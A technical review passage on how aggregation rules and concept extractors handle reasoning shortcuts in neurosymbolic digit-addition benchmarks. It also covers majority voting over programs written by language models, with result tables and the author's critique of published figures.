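Marroquin estimated the pixel probabilities by generating many complete images and counting how often each class occurred at each pixel, which is the count that MMP uses. *Probabilistic Solution of Ill-Posed Problems in Computational Vision* (Marroquin, Mitter and Poggio, 1987) applies Bayesian methods based on the same family of image models to several problems in early vision, the stage of image analysis that recovers properties such as depth from raw pictures. *The EM/MPM Algorithm for Segmentation of Textured Images* (Comer and Delp, 2001) attributes the weakness of the most probable image to its loss, which is the same whether one pixel is wrong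 or thousands are.

For quantities with a numerical scale, such as brightness or depth, a small error matters less than a large one. Marroquin shows that if the loss is the squared error, the best estimate is the permitted value closest to the average. None of the four rules takes averages, although the cell costs in path planning are also numbers. To find the path with the lowest expected cost, a planner would average the sampled costs in each cell and run the shortest-path algorithm once on the averages. This works because the expected cost of a path is the sum of the expected costs of its cells, even if the cells depend on each other.

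In *multi-label classification*, a system assigns several yes-or-no labels to one item, such as the topics of a news article. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) compares two losses for this task. *Hamming loss* is the share of wrong labels, and the marginal modes minimise it. *Subset 0/1 loss* is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the joint mode minimises it. Dembczyński and colleagues complained that papers often tested a new method on many losses without stating which one it was meant to minimise, as if one method could be best for all of them.

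The two losses constrain each other. The chance that a vector contains any wrong labels is at least the expected share of wrong labels, and at most that share times the number of labels. If 1% of labels are wrong and each vector has eight labels, between 1% and 8% of the vectors contain an error.

Dembczyński and colleagues also worked out how much worse a prediction can be when it minimises the wrong loss. If only a completely correct vector counts, choosing the marginal modes instead of the joint mode lowers accuracy by less than 0.5, but the drop can come arbitrarily close to 0.5, even with only three labels. Suppose (0, 0, 0) has probability 0.49, and (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have probability 0.255 each. The marginal modes are (1, 0, 0), which is never correct, while the joint mode, (0, 0, 0), is correct 49% of the time.

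Conversely, choosing the joint mode instead of the marginal modes can raise the Hamming loss by almost (m − 2)/(m + 2) for m > 3 labels. With eight labels, this bound is 0.6. Ten vectors of nearly equal probability come close to it: all zeros, all ones, and the eight vectors with a single 0 among 1s. If the vector of zeros is slightly more probable than the others, it is the joint mode, and about 80% of its labels are wrong on average. The marginal modes are all ones, and about 20% of them are wrong on average. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts of the dashcam task BDD-OIA, the bound is 0.83.

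The limit of 0.5 also applies to concepts with more than two values, such as digits, because the marginal modes and the joint mode can differ only if no vector has more than half of the probability. The formula for Hamming loss no longer applies, and the loss can be higher with ten values per digit.

Neither limit applies to outputs. In the three-digit XOR example, if the probabilities are accurate, PTM is always right and MMP never is, so using MMP instead of PTM lowers accuracy by 1, the maximum. In the familiar digit example, it lowers accuracy by 0.6. These losses are possible because the program can map many concept vectors to the same output, which adds up their probabilities, while the marginal modes can produce a different output.

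### Computing costs and explanations

All four rules use the same samples, so drawing them takes the same amount of computation for each rule. PTM and PMM then run the program on all L samples, although identical samples need only one run. TMP and MMP run the program once.

For adding two digits this hardly matters, even with the 1,000 samples per picture that van Krieken and colleagues drew on MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd to measure calibration properly. In path planning, however, each run is a search for the shortest path, and these searches quickly became the main bottleneck when training on large maps. At test time van Krieken and colleagues used eight samples per map, so PTM would need up to eight searches where MMP would need one.

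The rules also need different numbers of samples. TMP needs complete vectors to repeat, which rarely happens when there are many concepts. Suppose a map has 900 cells, and each sampled cost is the most probable one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A sample then matches the most probable map only about once in 8,500 draws. Eight samples would almost certainly all differ, leaving TMP with an eight-way tie. MMP has eight votes in every cell and would recover the most probable map more than 99.9% of the time. PTM needs only the paths to repeat, and many different maps have the same shortest path.

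PTM can need many samples too, when two outputs are almost equally probable. In the shifted digit example, 5 has probability 0.5 and 6 has 0.4. With eight samples, 5 wins outright only about 52% of the time and ties for first another 17%. With 1,000 samples, it wins practically always.

A system that makes the independence assumption doesn't need samples for TMP and MMP. It takes the most probable value of each concept from the network and runs the program once on those values. For PTM, it still has to sample concept vectors or add up the probabilities of all of them.

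TMP and MMP also explain their output, which follows from one concept vector that a person can inspect. With PTM, the winning output may come from many different vectors. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore use a second vote for their concept scores, which in their main results selects the most frequent complete vector. These concepts don't always produce the output that PTM returns. For the untidy 5 and 8, the system would answer 14 and show a 5 and an 8 as its concepts. Showing the most frequent vector among those that lead to the winning output would avoid this.

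### Votes over programs that a language model writes

A language model can replace the concept extractor. It translates a problem from English into logical statements, and a *solver*, software that works out what follows from them, finds the answer. The model sometimes mistranslates, so researchers sample several translations and choose the output by vote.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first has the model draft several plans in ordinary language. The model then writes a solver program for each plan and makes up to two attempts to repair any program that doesn't run. The solver tests every answer option against each program. Each question has exactly one right answer, so the system discards any program that allows no option or more than one. It then chooses the most common answer among the remaining programs, and in a tie it chooses the answer that appeared first.

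This is PTM with a filter applied first. Ni and colleagues justify the vote the same way, as an estimate of each answer's total probability over all plans and programs. Voting on the text of the programs, as in TMP, would work poorly because two programs with the same meaning rarely match word for word. The filter has no counterpart in digit addition, where every pair of digits has exactly one sum.

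On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, the method got 78.43% right with GPT-4. LINC, an earlier system that also takes a majority vote over several translations, got 37.83% with the same model. The two systems differ in more than one way, but the gap suggests that translation quality matters much more here than the vote.

In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) study programs that have to work on many test inputs. Running one program on all of them gives a vector of results, one per test. One rule, PTM, groups the programs whose vectors match exactly and chooses the largest group. They call this brittle, because two good programs may differ on a single unusual input and end up in different groups. Another rule, PMM, takes the most frequent result for each test separately. The combined vector can serve as a target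 for further training, but it may not match any program that the model wrote, so it is of little use to someone who needs a working program.

Functional Majority Voting chooses the sampled program whose results agree most often with those of the other programs across all tests. In an experiment on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 64 programs per problem. A single program was right 30.8% of the time on average, and the chosen program was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9% of the problems, so the vote achieved a good part of the highest score possible by choosing among them.

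This method counts agreement part by part, like PMM and MMP, but considers only vectors that occurred. One could do the same with concept vectors, although van Krieken and colleagues don't include such a rule in their comparison. In the familiar digit example, (2, 3) and (3, 2) tie for the most agreement, and both give 5. In the shifted example, (3, 4) has the most agreement and gives 7. The rule would be right both times, but two made-up examples are no evidence that it works in practice. It also depends on (3, 4) being sampled, and at a 10% share, that pair would be missing from 43% of sets of eight samples.

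Voting works best when wrong answers scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether they do, using two sizes of the language model Qwen3 that can answer with or without written-out reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so only the reasoning differs. For each problem, Althoubi drew eight answers and calculated the chance that two of the wrong ones coincide:

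C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of times wrong answer a occurs. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the larger model on the mathematics set MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. When wrong answers concentrate like this, a majority vote is more likely to select one of them.

The overall damage was small because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7, and those are the problems on which the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, data set and model did better than plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests.

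Agreement on wrong answers does more harm if a model then trains on the votes. When Launer and colleagues used voted results as training targets, the average program's score rose from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%. But the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell in every run, in one case from 48.9% to 44.2%. They attribute the drop to the model's tendency to agree on incorrect solutions, which the training then rewarded.

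The program in a concept-based system can concentrate errors by mapping different wrong concepts to the same output. In the shifted digit example, two wrong pairs drawn at random match with probability 0.27, but their sums match with probability 0.51, because (3, 2) and (1, 4) both sum to 5, and (2, 4) and (3, 3) both sum to 6. PTM counts votes after the program has merged these errors, whereas MMP counts them before.

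A vote over complete answers also can't return an answer that is missing from the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the responses in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the responses could have corrected the other 57%. MMP and PMM don't have this limit, because they can combine parts of different samples. In the shifted digit example, MMP still returns 7 without the sample (3, 4), because it takes the 3 from some samples and the 4 from others. Combining parts in the same way led MMP to return 6 in the familiar example.

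## How the concept extractor represents doubt

An aggregation rule can use only the concept values that the extractor samples. If several groundings fit the training data, the samples would ideally include values from all of them. Many extractors instead sample from a single grounding, and then the choice of rule makes no difference.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues distinguish two kinds of remedy. *Mitigation* is meant to make the system learn the intended grounding, while *awareness* is meant to make it uncertain about the concepts that the data leave ambiguous. The usual measure of awareness is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An aware system can still misread most digits. For example, a system that is 30% confident about every digit and gets 30% of them right has an ECE of zero.

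### Independent extractors

In the two-digit XOR task, take a picture of a 0 beside a 1. The output is 1, and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) explain it, so an aware extractor would give each pair a probability of 0.5. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss normally make the independence assumption, which rules this out. Let p be the probability that the left digit is a 1, and q the same for the right digit. The probability of the wrong output, 0, is then

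pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A perfect fit requires both products to be zero, so either p = 1 and q = 0, or p = 0 and q = 1. In both cases, the extractor is completely certain of one pair. If it gives each digit a probability of 0.5, all four pairs get 0.25, and the correct output gets only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the extractor towards certainty, but it may become certain of either the right digits or the swapped ones, depending on chance.

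The same thing happens on MNIST-Half. The three possible groundings map a 2 beside a 3 to (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). An independent extractor that gives each of the three possible values for each digit a probability of one third makes nine pairs equally likely. Only three of them add up to 5, so the correct sum gets a probability of one third.

Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that an independent extractor can rarely be aware. For yes-or-no concepts, it can mix several groundings only if, for every input, the competing concept vectors agree on some concepts and take every possible combination of values on the rest. The concepts they agree on must determine the output. This holds for a program that returns the first concept and ignores the second, because the extractor can then be certain of the first and undecided about the second. Giving the groundings arbitrary weights requires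 the stricter condition that each input has either one possible vector or two that differ in a single concept.

Programmers can avoid the limit in DeepProbLog by adding a hidden variable that selects a grounding, but the programs that come with shared benchmarks usually lack this variable.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* had reached the opposite conclusion from the Traffic Lights task, which uses the same pictures of 0s and 1s but returns 0 only when both digits are 1. This task has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately. Every picture with output 0 shows two 1s, so the network learns what a 1 looks like and then learns the 0 from the mixed pairs. Van Krieken and colleagues ran both tasks with three extractors. The *joint* extractor has one probability for each of the four pairs, and the *autoregressive* extractor predicts one digit, then uses it to predict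 the other. The standard loss rewards only the probability of the correct output. The even-spread loss rewards equal probability on every pair that gives the correct output.

| Extractor and loss | Traffic Lights: digits right | Traffic Lights: ECE | XOR: digits right | XOR: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.87% | 0.22% | 45.01% | 54.96% |
| Joint, standard | 69.32% | 29.74% | 53.55% | 45.03% |
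| Joint, even-spread | 75.73% | 0.77% | 45.61% | 6.62% |
| Autoregressive, standard | 99.91% | 0.09% | 45.00% | 54.97% |
| Autoregressive, even-spread | 88.83% | 14.98% | 50.99% | 10.24% |

All of these systems got more than 99% of the outputs right on both tasks. On XOR they all read about half of the digits correctly, as expected if nothing in the data favours either reading. The independent extractor has a standard deviation of 51 points, so it reads nearly all digits correctly in some runs and nearly none in others. The rows differ in whether the system's confidence reflects this.

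A more expressive extractor isn't enough to prevent overconfidence, since the autoregressive one was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one until the loss changed. The even-spread loss can also create unwarranted doubt. In Traffic Lights, it favors a probability of one third on each of the three pairs that give the output 1, even though the data determine the digits. No row in the table is best on both tasks, so someone who doesn't know whether a task has shortcuts can't just pick the safest combination.

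### BEARS: averaging conflicting groundings

BEARS, short for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts", trains several extractors one after another and averages their concept distributions. Each extractor can treat the concepts as independent, because averaging can still produce a distribution in which they are dependent. If one extractor is certain of (0, 1) and another of (1, 0), the average gives each of those pairs a probability of 0.5 and gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0. A single extractor that treats the concepts as independent can't represent this distribution.

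For this to work, the extractors must learn different groundings. Marconato and colleagues train extractor number t to maximise

log p_t(y|x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c|x) ‖ average of p_1, …, p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c|x))

The first term rewards the correct output. The second, a repulsion term, rewards an extractor for departing from the average of the ensemble so far. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The term is bounded because the average includes the new extractor. With two extractors, its maximum is log 2, reached when they put all their probability on different vectors. The third term, the entropy H, rewards each extractor for spreading its own probability. Marconato and colleagues found its effect negligible on the two digit sets, so the improvement there must come from disagreement between extractors.

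The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need careful tuning. If they are too small, all the extractors learn the same shortcut, and if they are too large, some no longer predict the outputs well. Five to ten extractors were enough in the experiments, and training time grows in proportion to their number.

On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept ECE from 69% to 37% on seen pairs and from 87% to 38% on unseen pairs. An ordinary ensemble, without this repulsion between concept distributions, reduced it only to 64% and 77%. Concept accuracy stayed at about 43% on seen pairs, which is the share of 0s and 1s, so the 2s, 3s and 4s were still almost all wrong. An even mixture of all three groundings should get about a third of them right. The ensembles therefore probably consisted mostly of the two shortcuts, which disagree but are both wrong.

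BEARS was uncertain about every value except 0. The uncertainty about 1 is justified, even though the training sums determine how the system must read a picture of a 1. Uncertainty is measured for each value across all pictures, and the system might also read a picture of a 3 as a 1 under one of the shortcuts.

Knowing which concepts a system is unsure of helps people decide which ones to label. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a puzzle with coloured shapes. They started with labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects the system was least certain about. With BEARS, DeepProbLog exceeded 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests, but without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than with objects chosen at random.

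### Diffusion: revealing concepts step by step

The diffusion models of van Krieken and colleagues represent dependence between concepts within a single network. Sampling begins with a placeholder, or *mask*, in every concept position. The network receives the picture and any concepts already revealed, and predicts a separate distribution for each masked concept. The sampler fills in one or more positions and repeats the process until no masks remain.

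In the XOR picture, the network might assign a probability of 0.5 to each value of the left digit. If the sampler then draws a 0 for that digit, the network can assign probability 1 to the right digit being a 1, and if it draws a 1, to the right digit being a 0. Each prediction treats the masked concepts as independent, but the two digits in a finished sample always differ, with (0, 1) and (1, 0) each appearing half of the time.

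Training runs in the other direction and needs a complete concept vector to start from. Since nobody has labelled the concepts, the system generates a candidate that fits the known output. For large problems it draws several vectors and keeps the one whose output has the fewest wrong parts. It then picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and masks each concept with probability t. The loss, averaged over many such draws, is

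−(1/t) Σ_i log p(c_i|revealed, x) − Σ_j log p(y_j|revealed, x) − H(q)

The first sum runs over the masked concepts and rewards the network for reconstructing the candidate. The second runs over the parts of the output and rewards placing probability on concept vectors from which the program computes that part correctly. The last term is the entropy of q, the distribution that generates the candidates. It rewards candidates that cover many possible explanations of the output.

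Van Krieken and colleagues weight the three parts separately and found the weights critical, as XOR illustrates. An extractor that is certain of the swapped digits has a loss of zero. For an extractor that gives each reading a probability of 0.5, the first part averages log 2, which the entropy cancels. But both digits are masked in a third of the draws on average, and the network then has to predict them independently, so the correct output gets a probability of only 0.5. This adds a third of log 2 to the loss. With equal weights, the shortcut therefore has the lower loss. The undecided extractor has the lower loss only if the entropy has more than 4/3 the weight of each of the other parts.

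The exact entropy is too hard to compute, so van Krieken and colleagues tried two substitutes, both based on the network's prediction when every concept is masked. *Conditional entropy* rewards an even spread over only the concept vectors that produce the correct output. *Unconditional entropy* rewards spread over all vectors, including those that produce a wrong output. The conditional version requires compiling the program into a form that makes the calculation fast, so they could use it on the digit sets but not in path planning.

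These are the results on MNIST-Half, averaged over ten runs. Neither BEARS nor the diffusion models received any concept labels.

| MNIST-Half | Digits right, seen pairs | Digits right, unseen pairs | ECE, seen pairs | ECE, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.76% | 38.97% | 69.40% | 86.67% |
| Semantic Loss | 42.88% | 38.92% | 70.61% | 87.95% |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.26% | 39.49% | 36.81% | 37.89% |
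| BEARS with Semantic Loss | 42.86% | 38.88% | 37.61% | 35.99% |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 79.41% | 57.22% | 37.93% | 32.82% |
| Diffusion, conditional | 71.16% | 61.84% | 4.62% | 11.17% |

MNIST-Even-Odd is much harder for all of them.

| MNIST-Even-Odd | Digits right, seen pairs | Digits right, unseen pairs | ECE, seen pairs | ECE, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.40% | 7.50% | 81.04% | 85.44% |
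| Semantic Loss | 0.33% | 7.07% | 82.18% | 86.96% |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 0.48% | 9.36% | 28.82% | 26.83% |
| BEARS with Semantic Loss | 0.19% | 6.25% | 34.51% | 32.61% |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 0.36% | 4.65% | 20.91% | 19.07% |
| Diffusion, conditional | 20.33% | 14.25% | 2.62% | 11.17% |

Some of the ECE values look odd. DeepProbLog read 42.76% of the digits in Half's seen pairs correctly, so complete confidence in every digit would give an ECE of 57.24%, but the reported ECE is 69.40%. An ECE that high would require low confidence in many of the digits the system read correctly, which seems unlikely, so the calculation may have used something other than single digits. The conditional diffusion model also has exactly the same ECE and standard deviation (1.35) on the unseen pairs of both data sets, which may be a copying error. The methods differ enough that their order is probably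 right, but the exact values are less reliable.

### Less confident, or better at reading digits?

Correct readings of 0s and 1s could explain most of the diffusion models' gain in concept accuracy on unseen pairs, even if the models didn't find the intended grounding. In Half, 0s and 1s make up 38.9% of the digits in those pairs, and the training data determine their grounding. If the conditional model read all of them correctly, its 61.84% accuracy means that it got about 38% of the 2s, 3s and 4s right. The same assumption gives 30% for the unconditional model. Picking one of the three groundings at random would give 33%.

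On unseen pairs, the models did about as well on the ambiguous digits as a random choice between the groundings. DeepProbLog did worse because it always chose a shortcut. On seen pairs, the same calculation gives 50% for the conditional model and 64% for the unconditional one. Training therefore favoured the intended grounding on seen pairs, but this preference largely disappeared on unseen ones.

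On Even-Odd, an extractor that spread its probability evenly over all 36 groundings would be right about 16.7% of the time, because each digit would have six possible values. The conditional model got 20.33% of digits right on seen pairs. If its ECE of 2.62% refers to single digits, its average confidence was also about 20%. Its probabilities reflected the uncertainty about the digits but carried little information about which values were correct. The unconditional model got almost no digits right on seen pairs, although its ECE was far lower than DeepProbLog's.

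The advantage over BEARS doesn't extend to real pictures. On the dashcam task BDD-OIA, van Krieken and colleagues could use only the unconditional version. It had a concept F1 of 18.50% and an ECE of 18.86%, compared with 19.25% and 16.00% for BEARS, and 10.41% and 38.89% for DeepProbLog. Marconato and colleagues had earlier measured an ECE of 84% for DeepProbLog and 58% for BEARS on this task, so these values depend heavily on the experimental setup.

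### One labelled picture per digit

Labels can resolve the ambiguity instead of merely representing it. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, labelled one picture of each digit and used these ten pictures as anchors. Their network turns every picture into a point in a space with many dimensions. The *prototype* of a digit is the average position of its labelled pictures. The probability that a new picture z shows the digit d falls with its distance from the prototype:

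p(d|z) ∝ exp(−‖z − prototype_d‖²)

The prototypes enter every prediction and therefore every update. In an ordinary network, an unlabelled picture affects training only through the network's output, so the labels can lose influence as unlabelled pictures accumulate. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared the prototype-based system with ordinary networks that first trained on the same ten pictures plus more than 150 altered copies. The table shows the share of digits each system classified correctly on Even-Odd.

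| Method | No digit labels | Training on labelled pictures first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 64% | 97% |
| Semantic Loss | 8% | 52% | 98% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 51% | 95% |

The paper describes its test pairs as out of distribution, but its output scores almost certainly come from pairs seen in training. The test set has 960 pictures, the same size as the usual in-distribution test set. Semantic Loss without labels also got 99% of the sums right while reading only 8% of the digits correctly, whereas a shortcut that misreads every digit gets at most 40.5% of the unseen sums right. The concept scores are still informative because the prototype network reads each digit separately, so the digit beside it shouldn't matter.

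The equations for Even-Odd imply that labels for one even digit and one odd digit should be enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments include nearly this case, with labels on every training picture of a 4 or a 9. With those labels, Logic Tensor Networks read 26% of the digits correctly and Semantic Loss read 30%. Since 4s and 9s make up a quarter of the digits in seen pairs, both systems apparently learned those two digits and little else. DeepProbLog got 1%, so it didn't learn even those. The equations require an extractor to read each digit consistently, which these extractors evidently didn't do.

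With the same labels, adding a training term that rewards varied concept predictions raised DeepProbLog to 97% and Logic Tensor Networks to 98%, but Semantic Loss only to 38%. Two labelled digits can therefore be enough, depending on the method and the rest of the training objective.

Missing labels matter more in other tasks. On Kand-Logic, a puzzle about the shapes and colours of objects, DeepProbLog with prototypes had a concept F1 of 0.94 when every concept had a labelled example. The score fell to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two. The version without labels scored 0.25.

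BDD-OIA was harder still. With 126 labelled dashcam pictures, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.08 to 0.16, with a reported spread of 0.15, but the F1 of its driving decisions fell from 0.61 to 0.41. The labels are part of the problem. In one picture, pedestrians are crossing the road, but they aren't labelled because the car stopped for a red light. A network can't learn what a pedestrian looks like from a few examples if the label depends on why the car stopped.

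### Anchors and unseen sums

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, did test on unseen pairs. Their method, Soft-PNet, also uses one labelled picture per digit but replaces the task-specific loss with a search. For each training picture, it keeps up to 20 digit pairs with the known sum and scores each pair by how well the two images match the prototypes for those digits. It occasionally swaps a pair for another with the same sum, usually one with a better score. On Even-Odd, the network then trains towards the best pair. If the sum is 10, for example, the search might choose between (2, 8) and (3, 7) by comparing the images with the labelled 2, 3, 7 and 8.

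The test has 960 pictures, each showing an even digit beside an odd one, a combination that never occurs in training. Of the 35 shortcuts on Even-Odd, 30 get none of these sums right, and the five with equal shifts get about 52% of them right.

| Method | Digits right | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding without anchors | 27.33% | 5.11% |
| Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.40% | 73.76% |
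| Soft-PNet | 96.44% | 92.99% |

Keeping more candidate pairs without anchors didn't help. A version that did this got 26.61% of the digits and 3.96% of the sums right. Judging by their layer sizes, both versions without anchors appear to process each digit separately, so separate processing alone doesn't prevent shortcuts.

Individual runs can differ widely from the averages. For prototypes with Semantic Loss, the standard deviation of the output accuracy is almost 30 points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that ended in a shortcut. Soft-PNet's standard deviation is 12 points, so one labelled picture per digit doesn't guarantee success with that method either. Comparisons with the diffusion models also need care, because those models had no labels and were tested on all 84 unseen pairs, 34 of which have two even or two odd digits.

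With good anchors, the choice of aggregation rule matters little. Soft-PNet uses MMP, which takes the most probable value of each digit and adds them. TMP would return the same sums because the method treats the digits as independent. MMP already gets 92.99% of the sums right, so no other rule could add more than about seven points on average. The square of the digit accuracy is 93.0%, almost exactly the share of correct sums, so nearly every misread digit leads to a wrong sum.

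Neither Andolfi and Giunchiglia nor Galván-López and colleagues report calibration, so their results don't show whether low confidence would reveal a run that ended in a shortcut.

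## What the four rules scored, and why one gains only out of distribution

Without digit labels, the diffusion models stay uncertain about many digits, so the voting rule can change their answers. In an appendix, van Krieken and colleagues compare all four rules on MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, using the same trained models and changing only the voting rule. Each score below is an average over ten training runs, with its spread, and each vote uses 1,000 samples per picture.

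| Sums right (%) | Half, seen pairs | Half, unseen pairs | Even-Odd, seen pairs | Even-Odd, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, PTM | 99.12 ± 0.18 | 28.45 ± 0.90 | 98.65 ± 0.31 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| Conditional, PMM | 99.12 ± 0.18 | 28.44 ± 0.91 | 98.65 ± 0.31 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| Conditional, TMP | 98.87 ± 0.23 | 28.46 ± 0.91 | 97.94 ± 0.49 | 0.18 ± 0.14 |
| Conditional, MMP | 60.16 ± 4.77 | 33.15 ± 1.40 | 25.14 ± 2.81 | 5.39 ± 0.45 |
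| Unconditional, PTM | 99.12 ± 0.10 | 10.95 ± 0.05 | 97.52 ± 0.44 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Unconditional, PMM | 99.12 ± 0.10 | 10.95 ± 0.05 | 97.52 ± 0.44 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Unconditional, TMP | 99.26 ± 0.26 | 15.71 ± 0.49 | 98.10 ± 0.37 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Unconditional, MMP | 79.42 ± 3.14 | 44.11 ± 4.87 | 87.64 ± 0.37 | 5.27 ± 0.52 |

MMP, which votes on each digit separately and then adds, is the only rule that scores very differently from the rest. With the unconditional variant on Half, it gets four times as many unseen sums right as PTM but scores 20 points lower on the seen pairs. With the conditional variant on Even-Odd, it loses 73.5 points on the seen pairs and gains 5.4 on the unseen ones.

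PTM and PMM score the same, presumably because the sum counts as a single output part. The one exception is 28.45% against 28.44%, a difference of about one picture among the 10,800 in ten runs. TMP scores close to PTM, except with the unconditional variant on Half, where its accuracy is 4.8 points higher on unseen sums and no lower on seen ones.

Van Krieken and colleagues report that MMP's gains and losses are significant at the 5% level under a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of individual runs. But they tried the other rules only after the Even-Odd results had puzzled them, so nobody predicted the gain before looking at these test sets. Still, a fluke is unlikely because the same pattern appears in two data sets and two variants.

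### Digits right and sums right

They also compared reporting the most frequent complete pair of digits, as in TMP, with reporting the most frequent value of each digit, as in MMP.

| Digits right (%) | Most frequent pair | Most frequent value of each digit |
|---|---|---|
| Half, unseen, conditional | 61.84 | 62.76 |
| Half, seen, unconditional | 79.41 | 80.56 |
| Half, unseen, unconditional | 57.22 | 70.40 |
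| Even-Odd, seen, conditional | 20.33 | 19.65 |
| Even-Odd, unseen, conditional | 15.60 | 14.56 |
| Even-Odd, seen, unconditional | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Even-Odd, unseen, unconditional | 4.65 | 1.16 |

Van Krieken and colleagues write that the most frequent pair usually does better, but in these seven comparisons it leads in only three. The one large gap is the 13 points on Half's unseen pairs with the unconditional variant, where MMP also gained most. (The 15.60% doesn't match the 14.25% in their main results. The sum accuracies differ from the main results too, but by less than half a point.)

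On Half, MMP's correct sums do seem to come from correctly read digits. If the unconditional model reads every 0 and 1 correctly, its overall digit accuracy of 70.40% means that it reads about 52% of the 2s, 3s and 4s correctly. If errors are also independent, about 47% of the sums on the unseen pairs should be correct, and MMP got 44.11%. For the conditional variant, the same calculation gives 36%, and the actual result was 33.15%.

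On Even-Odd, van Krieken and colleagues credit MMP's correct sums to the models' relatively high concept accuracy on unseen pairs. But with the unconditional variant, MMP's digits are right only 1.16% of the time, so both digits can be right in at most 1.16% of pictures. At least 4.1 of its 5.27 percentage points of sum accuracy must therefore come from pictures where both digits are wrong and the errors cancel. Using the most frequent digits instead of the most frequent pair gave this model more correct sums but fewer correct digits.

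On their other benchmarks, van Krieken and colleagues found that the other rules performed about as well as PTM or marginally worse, but they give no figures. This is hardly surprising for four-digit addition, because they left out the input through which one digit's value could influence another, and the model reads about 99% of digits correctly. They ran this check on validation data, which resemble the training data, so it can't show how the rules would compare after a distribution shift.

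### Dependence alone doesn't hurt MMP

According to van Krieken and colleagues, MMP loses so much on seen pairs because the two digits depend strongly on each other in the training data. In Half, a 3 only ever appears beside a 2. MMP counts the digits separately, so it ignores this dependence.

That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that all 1,000 samples for a picture add up to 5. Every sample with a 2 on the left then has a 3 on the right, so the left 2 and the right 3 receive exactly the same number of votes. In general, if every sample adds up to s,

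votes for v on the left = votes for s − v on the right.

Whichever value scores highest on the left, its complement scores highest on the right, so MMP returns s. The dependence between the two sides is about as strong as it can be, but leaving it out of the calculation does not make MMP less accurate here.

The exception is a tie. If (2, 3) and (3, 2) each get exactly 500 votes, MMP may combine a 2 with a 2. But two equally likely pairs tie exactly only about 2.5% of the time with 1,000 samples, and the losses in the table run from 10 to 74 points. (The argument is also specific to programs like two-digit addition, where one concept and the output determine the other concept. In three-digit XOR, MMP can fail even when every sample gives the right output.)

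So MMP's losses on seen pairs must involve samples that don't add up to the right sum, which an ideally trained model wouldn't produce. Marconato and colleagues prove in the BEARS paper that if each picture determines its concepts and the concepts determine the output, an extractor with a perfect training score is a mixture of groundings that all give the right outputs. Every sample from such a mixture adds up to the right sum. PTM's score doesn't reveal departures from this ideal as long as the right sum gets more votes than any other.

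On Even-Odd, the unconditional model classifies almost no seen digit correctly and has a calibration error of 21%, which suggests that the winning value of a digit typically gets only about a fifth of the votes. Even with samples spread that widely, MMP gets 87.64% of the sums right, which makes sense if most of the samples still add up correctly. The one-fifth estimate relies on the published calibration errors, some of which look odd, as the DeepProbLog figures did.

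### How the samples come to break the sum

The likely cause is the network's design. The argument below is an inference from the published description, and van Krieken and colleagues don't make it themselves.

The model passes each digit's image separately through the same convolutional network. To predict a digit, a final layer combines the features of that digit's image with the current values in both positions, each either a digit or a mask. The layer does not receive the other image's features. Sampling fills in one digit at a time, in random order. The first digit sampled depends only on its own image, and the second depends on its own image and the first digit's value.

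This is enough for a picture of a 3 in Half. A 3 always appears beside a 2, so the sum is always 5, and if the 2 has been read as a 4, the network can learn to read the 3 as a 1. A picture of a 2 is harder because a 2 can appear beside a 3 or a 4, so the sum may be 5 or 6. If the neighbour has been read as a 3, it may be a real 3, in which case the network should read the 2 as a 2. Or it may be a 4 misread as a 3, as in the first shortcut, in which case the network should read the 2 as a 3. The final layer would need the other image to tell these cases apart, but it doesn't receive it.

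The size of the effect is easy to calculate if we assume that the first digit takes each of its possible values equally often and the second follows the training data. One example is a picture of a 2 beside a 3, with 12 samples drawn, six in each order.

| Sampled pair | 2 filled in first | 3 filled in first | Total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
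| (4, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
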